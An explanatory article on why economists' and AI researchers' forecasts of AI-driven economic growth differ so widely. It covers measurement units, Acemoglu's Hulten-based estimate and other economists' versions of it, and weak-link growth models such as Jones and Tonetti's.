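# Why economists and AI researchers expect different economic growth from AI

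## What the forecasts measure and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises economic output when it lets the same workforce produce more. Since 2023, economists, AI researchers and technology executives have published many forecasts of how large that gain will be, and the forecasts differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, calculated that AI will add at most about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years (listed in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, has written that the coming decade could bring growth of 30% a year or more. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote him in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* as one of several AI insiders who expect double-digit rates.

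These two numbers measure different things. Acemoglu estimated an upper bound on how much AI would add to productivity growth, beyond what would have happened without it. Aschenbrenner wrote about how fast the whole economy could grow. The gap is still enormous after adjusting for these differences, but explaining it requires first putting the figures into the same units.

### Output and productivity

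Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. US GDP growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI company staff and others. Some writers on AI instead use gross world product, the total for all countries. Others use GDP per person, which leaves out growth that comes from population increase.

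Output can grow because people work more, because they have more capital to work with (machines, buildings, software), or because they have found better methods. Economists call the contribution of better methods total factor productivity, or TFP. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a standard equation for this:

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is TFP. They set α, the weight on labour, at 0.7. If hours worked rise by 1% in a year, capital by 2% and output by 2.3%, labour accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 0.6, which leaves 1.0 for TFP. Statisticians compute TFP as this remainder because they can't observe it directly.

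A rise in TFP usually leads to a larger rise in output per worker, because better methods make new machines worth buying. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, the eventual gain is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times the TFP gain. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker. If the TFP range is compared with another forecaster's GDP estimate, part of the difference comes only from using different measures.

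### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can raise an economy's output once, which economists call a level effect, or raise its growth rate permanently, which they call a growth effect. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek worked through both in a 2023 essay that Cunningham summarises. They supposed that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive and that such work makes up about 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a level effect of 18%, which they spread over ten years. They then added one percentage point to annual growth as the growth effect, reasoning that more productive researchers also make discoveries faster.

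If productivity grows 1.5% a year without AI, after twenty years it would be 1.35 times its present level. It would be 1.59 times its present level if AI had only a level effect, and 1.93 times if AI had both a level effect and a growth effect. After forty years, productivity would still be 18% above the no-AI baseline with the level effect alone, and about 75% above it with both.

During the first decade, it is hard to tell a one-time gain in output from a lasting rise in the growth rate. An 18% gain spread over ten years adds about 1.7 points to annual growth, and the yearly figures would look much the same if growth had risen permanently. A forecast that gives only a ten-year average therefore leaves open whether the faster growth will last.

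### What small and large growth rates add up to

Growth compounds, so an economy that grows at an annual rate g for n years becomes (1 + g)^n times as large. The rates below all appear in this debate.

| Growth per year | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.28 | 28 |
| 3.5% | 1.41 | 20 |
| 18% | 5.2 | 4 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 2.6 |

One extra percentage point of annual growth, sustained for a decade, leaves the economy about 10% larger than it would have been. That is a lot of money, but few people would call it a transformation. At 30% annual growth, the economy would grow almost fourteenfold over the same period.

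For this reason, Moll and Imas suggest starting from the level, by asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and then converting the answer to an annual growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years has grown by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large has grown by 16.6% a year, and would be a hundred times as large after thirty years at that pace. Moll and Imas suspect that most people who answer in levels would arrive at much lower growth rates than people who name a rate directly.

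Comparisons of these forecasts can understate or overstate how far apart they are. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and the 18% that Korinek reached in one set of simulations. But 0.71% is a total for ten years and 18% is an annual rate. Ten years at 18% would make output more than 400% larger, so the true difference is far greater than 25-fold. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling takes. Two doublings within the decade would need growth of about 15% a year, which is extraordinary but far below 100%.

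### Explosive growth and ordinary booms

The most ambitious forecasts are of explosive growth. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether AI could make it grow ten times as fast. He called growth of 30% a year explosive, and most later writers have kept his threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition that excludes recoveries, requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it climbed back to 95 the next year, growth would be 36%, but output would still be below its earlier peak. In *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, Clancy and Besiroglu add that the fast growth must last at least a decade.

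A boom is a spell of fast growth at rates that countries have reached before. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century peaked at around 12% a year. In September 2026, Elon Musk guessed that AI would lift US growth from about 2% to about 4% in 2027. That would be a large boom, but far below the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026) puts his figure far above any mainstream forecast for that year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year, which would match or beat East Asia's best years in a country that is already rich, but is at most half the explosive rate. A critic can therefore be right that explosive growth is unlikely without showing that Amodei's forecast is wrong.

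The period a forecast covers matters as much as the growth rate it predicts. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen by the end of this century. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next ten to fifteen years and explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. They have also bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Because these forecasts cover different periods, they could both be right.

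### From what AI can do to what the economy produces

Every forecast of AI's effect on growth combines three judgements: what AI systems can do (capabilities), how far they spread through firms and into their work (adoption), and how much output rises once firms use them. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek, now head of transformative AI economic studies at Anthropic, gives the reason for separating the first two: an AI that does "amazing things but nobody uses it" has no economic impact.

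Karger and colleagues told survey respondents that their scenarios described AI capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. They counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human.

Anthropic's economists have published a model that puts numbers on all three judgements. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the US economy to 2030. In the middle scenario, AI can perform half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, but companies do not use it for everything it could do. AI does 12% of the economy's tasks, and GDP is 8.3% larger than it would have been without AI. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of tasks and GDP is 1.6% larger,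 while in the extreme one it does nearly a third of tasks and GDP is 32% larger, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Each percentage point of tasks thus adds about 0.4% to GDP in the modest scenario and about 1% in the extreme one. The gain per task is larger in the extreme scenario because AI outperforms people at most knowledge work and does nearly all of it on its own.

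Two forecasters can agree on almost everything and still publish very different forecasts if they disagree about how much firms will use AI. In a hypothetical case, both believe that AI will be able to do half of the economy's tasks within ten years, and that it cuts the cost of each task it takes over by 30%. The first expects firms to use it for a tenth of those tasks, and the second expects six tenths. The first therefore forecasts a gain of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.5% of output, and the second forecasts 9%. Over the decade, that adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in the first forecast and nearly 0.9 in the second.

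Real forecasters differ in the same way. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on each input differently, and got 0.68 percentage points a year where he had 0.07. Moll and Imas agree with the technologists about capabilities, and think an explosion in what AI can do is already happening. But they disagree with them about how quickly automation will spread through the economy and where people will then spend their money. They suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline, but decline to call it a forecast.

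AI could do the research that produces better AI, and much of the case for explosive growth depends on this feedback loop.

An unconditional forecast covers what will happen, while a conditional one covers what would happen in a stated scenario. This distinction gets lost when figures are repeated. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15% a year, and Financial Express stresses that it is not a prediction. The same caution applies to GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI that gives 30% annual growth in world output by 2035 under its default settings. Cunningham records that Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he does not personally expect such growth so soon.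 Lists of forecasts, including Cunningham's, tend to put such model outputs in the same column as figures that forecasters actually expect.

### Who counts as an economist and who as an AI researcher

Most of the published estimates come from economists at universities, banks such as Goldman Sachs, and public bodies such as the OECD and the IMF. Not all of their forecasts are cautious. Only two of the fourteen forecasts that Cunningham lists reach double digits, and one of those, the 18% forecast, is by the economists Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Economists also developed most of the mathematics of explosive growth.

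"AI researcher" is a vaguer label. Academic machine-learning researchers are the largest group it covers, and in surveys they have mostly answered questions about capabilities. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform humans at all tasks and got a median answer of 2047, which is not a direct forecast of GDP. Staff at AI laboratories, like Douglas, see new systems before the public does, which is a reason to give their growth forecasts more weight. The heads of those laboratories also raise money based on what AI may do to the economy, which is a reason to give their forecasts less.

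Other forecasts come from researchers at independent institutes and foundations. Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and Erdil and Besiroglu wrote theirs at Epoch AI. These researchers follow AI closely and use economists' growth models, and they have made the fullest arguments for explosive growth.

Professional forecasters are a third group, separate from economists and AI researchers. The best known are the superforecasters, most of whom scored in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They earned the title with accurate forecasts on other subjects, mostly geopolitics, and need no training in economics or AI. Survey categories can also combine different groups. The "AI experts" surveyed by Karger and colleagues are 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers, many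 from think tanks.

Some people fit both labels. Charles Jones, one of the best-known theorists of economic growth, co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios. Philip Trammell helped write the survey by Karger and colleagues, and earlier co-wrote Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which reviews the models in which AI transforms growth. Korinek was an economist at the University of Virginia when he worked on that review. He also wrote or co-wrote the 2023 essay with the 18% level effect, the simulations that reach 18% a year, and an Anthropic scenario in which AI makes the US economy 1.6% larger by 2030.

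## The published forecasts and how the modest ones are calculated

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected fourteen forecasts, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI would add to annual growth. Several come from organisations that advise governments, central banks or businesses. They include McKinsey, a consultancy; the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks; the European Central Bank (ECB); and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. In ten of the fourteen, AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year or less. The table leaves out two of these ten, both between 0.2 and 1.3 points.

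| Date | Author | Quantity | Added growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | US output per worker, in the decade after firms widely adopt AI | 1.5 |
| May 2023 | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Productivity, with a level effect and a growth effect | 2.8 |
| June 2023 | McKinsey | Productivity in 47 countries | 0.1–0.6 |
| March 2024 | Korinek and Suh | GDP in a simulation where AI can do all work within 20 years | 18 |
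| April 2024 | Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.07 |
| May 2024 | BIS | GDP in a model that takes faster productivity growth as given | 2.5 |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | Productivity | 0.68–1.3 |
| December 2024 | OECD | US TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| March 2025 | Bergeaud and colleagues, for the ECB | Euro-area TFP | 0.29 |
| March 2025 | Erdil and colleagues, Epoch AI | World output in the GATE model | 30 |
| April 2025 | IMF | European productivity over five years | 0.2 |
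| September 2025 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | US productivity and GDP | 0.15 |

### Why the figures are not alike

The right-hand column mixes several quantities. Acemoglu's 0.07 points are extra TFP growth. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) also converts his ten-year TFP gain of 0.66% into GDP. GDP would be 1.16% higher if the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, and as much as 1.56% higher if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation. All three figures use the same assumptions about what AI can do.

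Goldman Sachs' forecast of 1.5 points is for output per worker, and its ten years begin only once firms have widely adopted AI. Its economists observed that past productivity booms started about twenty years after the technical breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses were using the technology. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore doesn't contradict their forecast. McKinsey's figure depends on which technologies it covers. Cunningham records 0.1 to 0.6 points, while Acemoglu cites a McKinsey estimate of up to 1.5 to 3.4 points in advanced economies, which includes other automation as well as AI.

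The two largest numbers are model outputs. The 18% in Korinek and Suh's row is the growth rate their simulated economy reaches with full automation, well above its average for the first decade. Acemoglu summarises the paper's baseline as GDP doubling in ten years, or about 7% a year, and Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, as GDP tripling in fifteen years, or a little under 8%. The 30% comes from GATE, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth within ten years, citing longer timelines and doubts about the model. AI Frontiers still uses GATE's figure as the top of the range in a chart that puts the gap between forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. The chart applies a growth rate for the whole world to US GDP.

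BIS economists assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and then modelled how GDP would respond. Their figure therefore includes no separate estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Seven of the fourteen modest forecasts, including both from the OECD, use Acemoglu's formula or an adaptation of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent estimates would be.

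Korinek is the main exception among the economists, though some of his scenarios are modest. Among AI researchers, the best-known exception is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he expected growth to stay at the 2% of recent decades as AI spreads, because computers and smartphones also spread too gradually to show up as a jump in GDP.

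### Forecasts from 2026

In the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, the median forecast in every group, including AI company staff, was 2.5% annual GDP growth. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The survey medians are between half a point and one point above this baseline, though some of the difference may have causes other than AI. In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

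Laboratory heads give much higher numbers. Musk's guess of 4% for 2027 is the easiest to check, because the official figures will be out in early 2028. Amodei's forecast of 10–15% a year has no date by which it can be checked, and Clark's forecast of a $44 trillion economy is conditional. Musk's and Amodei's figures are total growth rates, while most of Cunningham's are additions to growth, so about two percentage points must be subtracted from Musk's and Amodei's before comparing them with Cunningham's.

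### Hulten's theorem

The modest forecasts rest on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It links savings in individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. Suppose that a task accounts for 5% of GDP and a new tool makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce what it did before with 0.5% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.5%. Adding up such gains over all tasks gives

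$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i \, \pi_i$$

where s_i is the share of GDP that task i accounts for and π_i is the proportion by which its cost falls.

Hulten's theorem follows from the definition of GDP as the sum of every task's output multiplied by its price. If one task's output rises by 1% with no extra labour or capital, GDP rises by 1% multiplied by that task's share of GDP. Workers and machines will also move between tasks, and prices will change. The theorem ignores these indirect effects because firms in a competitive economy have already put each worker and machine where it earns most, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing to GDP. This is safe as long as the change in technology is small.

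The result holds whether AI takes over a task or helps a worker do it faster, because only the cost saving matters. A forecaster needs two numbers, the share of GDP that AI affects and the average cost saving within that share. Acemoglu argues that this calculation constrains forecasts, because anyone who predicts a huge gain has to say which of the two numbers is huge.

### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

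**Exposed tasks.** Tyna Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to classify 19,265 work tasks from a US database of occupations by how much of each task AI could do, allowing for software that developers might later build on language models. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. He weighted occupations by their total wages and found that 20% of US labour tasks are exposed.

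**Profitable tasks.** AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than the worker. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years, but they looked only at computer vision, the analysis of images. Acemoglu applied their percentage to all exposed tasks because he had no other estimate, and he admits that this is "not an innocuous step". The share of GDP that AI affects is then

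$$0.20 \times 0.23 = 0.046$$

**Savings on labour.** Acemoglu used a figure of 27%, the average of the results from two studies. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, white-collar workers with ChatGPT finished 20- to 30-minute writing tasks 40% faster than those without it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant sped up the work of customer service staff at a company by 14%. Acemoglu left a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI coding tool completed a task 55.8% faster, out of his baseline because the tool's training suited that task unusually well.

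**Savings on total cost.** Wages are only part of what a task costs. In the industries that do the exposed work, labour's share is 0.535, so the total saving is

$$0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.144$$

Multiplying the affected share by the saving gives the gain in TFP over ten years:

$$0.046 \times 0.144 = 0.0066$$

This is the 0.66% in the published article, which is less than 0.07 points a year. The working paper of April 2024 had 0.71%, as the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) shows, and many writers still repeat that number. The 20%, 23% and 27% are the same in both versions. With those inputs, 0.71% requires a labour share of about 0.57, and the published article gives 0.576 as the average across all industries. Acemoglu most likely replaced an economy-wide labour share with one for the exposed industries. The change makes no practical difference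 to the forecast.

Acemoglu then lowers the estimate, because the experiments covered work that AI learns easily. Easy tasks, such as transcribing or grading, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, unlike diagnosing, hiring or caring for people. He classifies about 73% of exposed work as easy and assumes a labour saving of only 7% on the rest, half of what the customer service study found. This reduces the total to 0.53%. He calls the assumptions behind this step speculative, and the 7% is a guess, since he had no experiment on hard tasks to draw on.

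### How other economists change the inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to growth, based on earlier technological revolutions. They also used Acemoglu's formula, which gave a median of 0.68 points a year. Their results from the formula range from 0.07, which is Acemoglu's own estimate, to 1.24, according to *Ignore the doomsayers* by Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel. The median comes to about 7% over a decade. At Acemoglu's saving of 14.4%, that would require AI to affect nearly half of the economy, compared with his figure of 4.6%.

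The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, assumes a saving of 30% per task, close to Acemoglu's 27%. Its result is larger than Acemoglu's because it uses projections of how many firms will adopt AI and models the economy sector by sector, so a productivity gain in one sector lowers costs for the sectors that buy from it. Spending also shifts towards sectors where AI helps little, which reduces the overall gain (the Baumol effect). A later version of the abstract, reproduced by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か* (2025), raises the estimated TFP gain from 0.25–0.6 to 0.3–0.9 percentage points a year.

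The same OECD approach gives different results across countries. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in countries such as the US and the UK, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan. Finance and information technology, where AI can help with more of the work, make up a larger share of the economy in the first group, which also adopts AI more widely.

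Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) doubles the exposure to 42% of jobs, counting a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its tasks. It keeps the 23% for profitability, lets the labour saving grow from 25% to 40% over several decades, and bases the speed of adoption on the commercial web and cloud computing. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The yearly contribution peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then shrinks, so AI raises the level of GDP over half a century but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

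IMF economists who applied the framework to Europe started with almost the same inputs as Acemoglu. Their preferred scenario, which pools evidence from several studies, gives a gain of about 1% over five years. They stopped at five years because they thought the framework couldn't capture longer-term transformation.

Evidence from 2025 on how people use AI changes the result much more. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, compares Acemoglu's inputs with those Anthropic published in January 2026. The share of wages is about the same, between 18% and 20%. But Anthropic found that tasks went 9 to 12 times faster in conversations with Claude, its own AI system, while the earlier experiments had found 1.2 to 1.6 times. Anthropic also dropped the 23% filter, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. The result is 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to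 1.2 after allowing for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks elsewhere in the work.

Acemoglu's formula gives nearly the same number from these inputs. A task done ten times faster takes 90% less time, so the TFP gain is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.535, or about 9.6%. With his allowance for extra capital, GDP is about 17% above the baseline after ten years, or 1.6 points of extra growth a year. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure, and people bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the speedups probably overstate what an average worker would gain. Even so, this estimate is far below the growth that Anthropic's chief executive talks about.

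### The highest growth the formula can give

The inputs can be raised much further. If half of all tasks are exposed and firms automate every exposed task, with Acemoglu's saving unchanged, TFP rises by 7.2% over ten years, or by 7.7% with the labour share that the working paper implies. Both are under one point a year. The table also includes an economy in which labour costs nothing.

| Assumption | Share of GDP affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
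|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's published inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Half of tasks exposed, all automated | 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7 |
| The same, with 90% off labour costs | 50% | 48% | 24% | 2.2 |
| All tasks, with free labour | 100% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 4.7 |

The formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. AI cannot affect more than 100% of GDP or save more than the whole cost of labour, so the gain can't exceed labour's share of total cost. That gain is a one-time rise in the level of output, whereas ten years of explosive growth would make output almost fourteen times as large as today's.

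The approximation gets worse as the changes get larger, however. In the last row, the economy needs only 42.4% of its former resources to make the same output, so it could make 2.36 times as much with all of them. That is a gain of 136% rather than 57.6%, or 9% a year for a decade. Growth that fast would be historic in a rich country, though it is less than a third of the explosive rate.

Acemoglu's full model, from which he derives the shortcut, has no such ceiling. In it, the economy uses some of its output to make machines, which produce more output. He has to impose a condition that limits this feedback, because otherwise output "can reach infinity". Korinek and Suh also use a task model, and they get 18% because they let AI take over all the tasks. The low ceiling therefore comes from assuming that AI's effects are small enough for Hulten's theorem to apply, and a forecaster who doubts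 that assumption will not learn much from the 0.66%.

### The objection that AI will improve

Cunningham criticizes most academic forecasts for assuming that AI will not become more capable, and says Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel all extrapolate from existing systems. The criticism is fair for the 27% saving, which is based on experiments with tools from 2022 and 2023, but less fair for the exposure figure, which allows for software that did not yet exist.

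Acemoglu replies that reasonable improvements in AI would change his estimate little. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, firms could profitably automate 30% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, and the ten-year gain would rise from 0.66% to about 0.9%. He adds that even 0.66% may be too high, because fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019 and because reorganising a firm around a new technology is slow and expensive. The 2019 figure predates ChatGPT and is a poor guide to adoption now. The point about reorganisation is stronger, since it applies however good the models become.

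A second objection is that the calculation leaves out some of the ways AI could raise productivity. Acemoglu names four: taking over tasks, helping workers with tasks they keep, improving work that machines already do, and creating new tasks. He puts numbers only on the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from these four channels to ask why his forecast is so far below those of other economists. The Penn Wharton researchers also leave out new products and improvements in quality, and they urge caution with their projections for that reason.

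Acemoglu replies that some new tasks would raise GDP while making people worse off. His example is a study in which college students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 a month to have everyone they know leave. If AI creates more business of this kind, he calculates, it might add 2% to GDP and reduce welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He describes these numbers as very speculative. They also concern whether growth would be good for people, and don't settle how fast GDP would grow.

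The most important omission is research, because adding up cost savings on existing tasks misses any growth from faster science. Aghion and colleagues call their median a lower bound for this reason. Acemoglu leaves out scientific advances because he considers large ones unlikely within ten years. Hulten's theorem neither supports nor contradicts that judgement about timing.

Faster progress in AI would not resolve the disagreement for most economists, though. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expect AI to far exceed today's systems by 2030, but they still forecast GDP and productivity close to their historical trends.

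## Weak links: why automating most tasks may not speed growth much

AI could do most of the economy's work and growth could still be modest, if the remaining work limits how much the economy can produce. Economists use two ideas to make this argument, the Baumol effect and the weak link, which writers on AI often treat as one.

### Where spending goes and what limits output

The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is the tendency of spending to shift to the sectors where productivity rises least. Suppose factories learn to make televisions with a tenth of the labour, while a nursery still needs one carer for every few children. Televisions become cheap, and households buy more of them, but not ten times as many. Nurseries have to raise pay to keep carers who could earn more elsewhere, so childcare takes up a growing share of household budgets even if no child gets more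 of it. Average productivity growth slows because the fast-improving sector now makes up a smaller share of the economy.

A weak link is a task that stays slow or costly and so limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. The economist Michael Kremer described production this way in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares this to a car whose weaker parts limit its top speed, even though other parts could withstand 300 miles an hour.

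Both effects can appear in one hospital. Suppose AI reads all the hospital's scans instantly and for free, but the number of nurses stays the same. The number of patients the hospital can treat still depends on the nurses, who are the weak link. Nurses' pay also becomes a larger share of the budget, which is the Baumol effect.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, a defence of the GATE model, Potlogea and Ho (2025) use "Baumol effects" to mean weak links, or tasks holding each other back. Baumol effects and weak links are easy to confuse because the same number determines both in most models. But evidence that spending has shifted away from a cheap technology doesn't show that the economy has reached a limit on output.

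### The production function

That number is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use about 10σ% more of it relative to the rest. At an elasticity of 0.5, they use about 5% more, so the task's share of spending falls. At 1, they use about 10% more, and the share stays the same. Above 1, the increase in use outweighs the lower price, so the share grows.

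A constant-elasticity (CES) production function builds this number into a formula for total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a version of it that, without their weights for each task and their term for general productivity, is

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here Y is total output, Y_i is the output of task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. At an elasticity of one half both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

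$$Y = \frac{1}{\int_0^1 \frac{1}{Y_i}\,di}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which also gives the average speed of a journey. A driver who covers half the distance at 50 km/h can't average more than 100 km/h, even by covering the other half instantly.

### What happens when AI makes tasks free

Take an economy with its workers spread evenly over all tasks, each task producing 1, so that total output is also 1. AI then makes a share s of the tasks free. Their output becomes unlimited, and their terms in the integral fall to zero. If the workers stay where they are, each remaining task still produces 1, and total output is

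$$Y = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

Output doubles when half of the tasks are free, and rises tenfold when nine tenths are.

Workers who lose their tasks will probably look for others, however. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those has 1/(1−s) times as many workers and produces that many times as much. Output is then

$$Y = \frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

This gives 4 times the original output when half of tasks are automated, and 100 times when nine tenths are. Radiology shows the same move within a single job. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

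If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, there is no cap on total output. When half of the tasks produce a hundred times as much, total output rises tenfold, and when they produce a million times as much, it rises a thousandfold. If the elasticity is one half and workers don't move between tasks, total output not quite doubles in both cases.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, automating a share s of tasks can raise output to at most (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's level if workers stay in their current tasks, or (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) times if they move to the tasks that remain. The table gives both limits, with today's output as 1.

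| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | Nine tenths free, workers stay | Nine tenths free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | no cap | no cap | no cap | no cap |

The caps limit the level of output, but how fast the economy approaches them depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks. An economy that reached the hundredfold cap in twenty years would grow by an average of 26% a year. Even with weak links, then, growth could still be very fast for a decade or two, unless the elasticity is low, automation is slow, or displaced workers can't do the remaining work.

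Jones and Tonetti apply the workers-stay formula to real sectors. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of one half, and by 0.9% at 0.3, the value they prefer. They calculate that AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of labour income and a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 18%. Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's summer 2026 article, GDP rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

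These gains are small partly because of the assumption that displaced workers produce nothing afterwards. If the cognitive workers all moved to the remaining labour tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48% instead of 18%. Spread over fifteen years, that gain would roughly double US growth. Few software engineers could quickly become competent electricians or nurses, so the actual gain probably lies between the two figures.

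### Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, have built a full growth model based on weak links and fitted it to US data. They have released several drafts and warn that the numbers may change. The figures here come from the draft of 29 March 2026 unless another is named.

The model assumes that output requires a fixed set of tasks, all essential, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Inventions provide new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. The model leaves out new tasks because, with weak links, adding an essential task could reduce output.

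Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

This leads to an equation for productivity growth:

$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times \text{gap}$$

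Productivity growth equals a baseline plus capital's share of income, s_K, times a gap. The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus growth from all other sources of productivity. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1% a year, a capital share of 0.35 and a gap of 3.6 percentage points. That gives productivity growth of −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the official figure.

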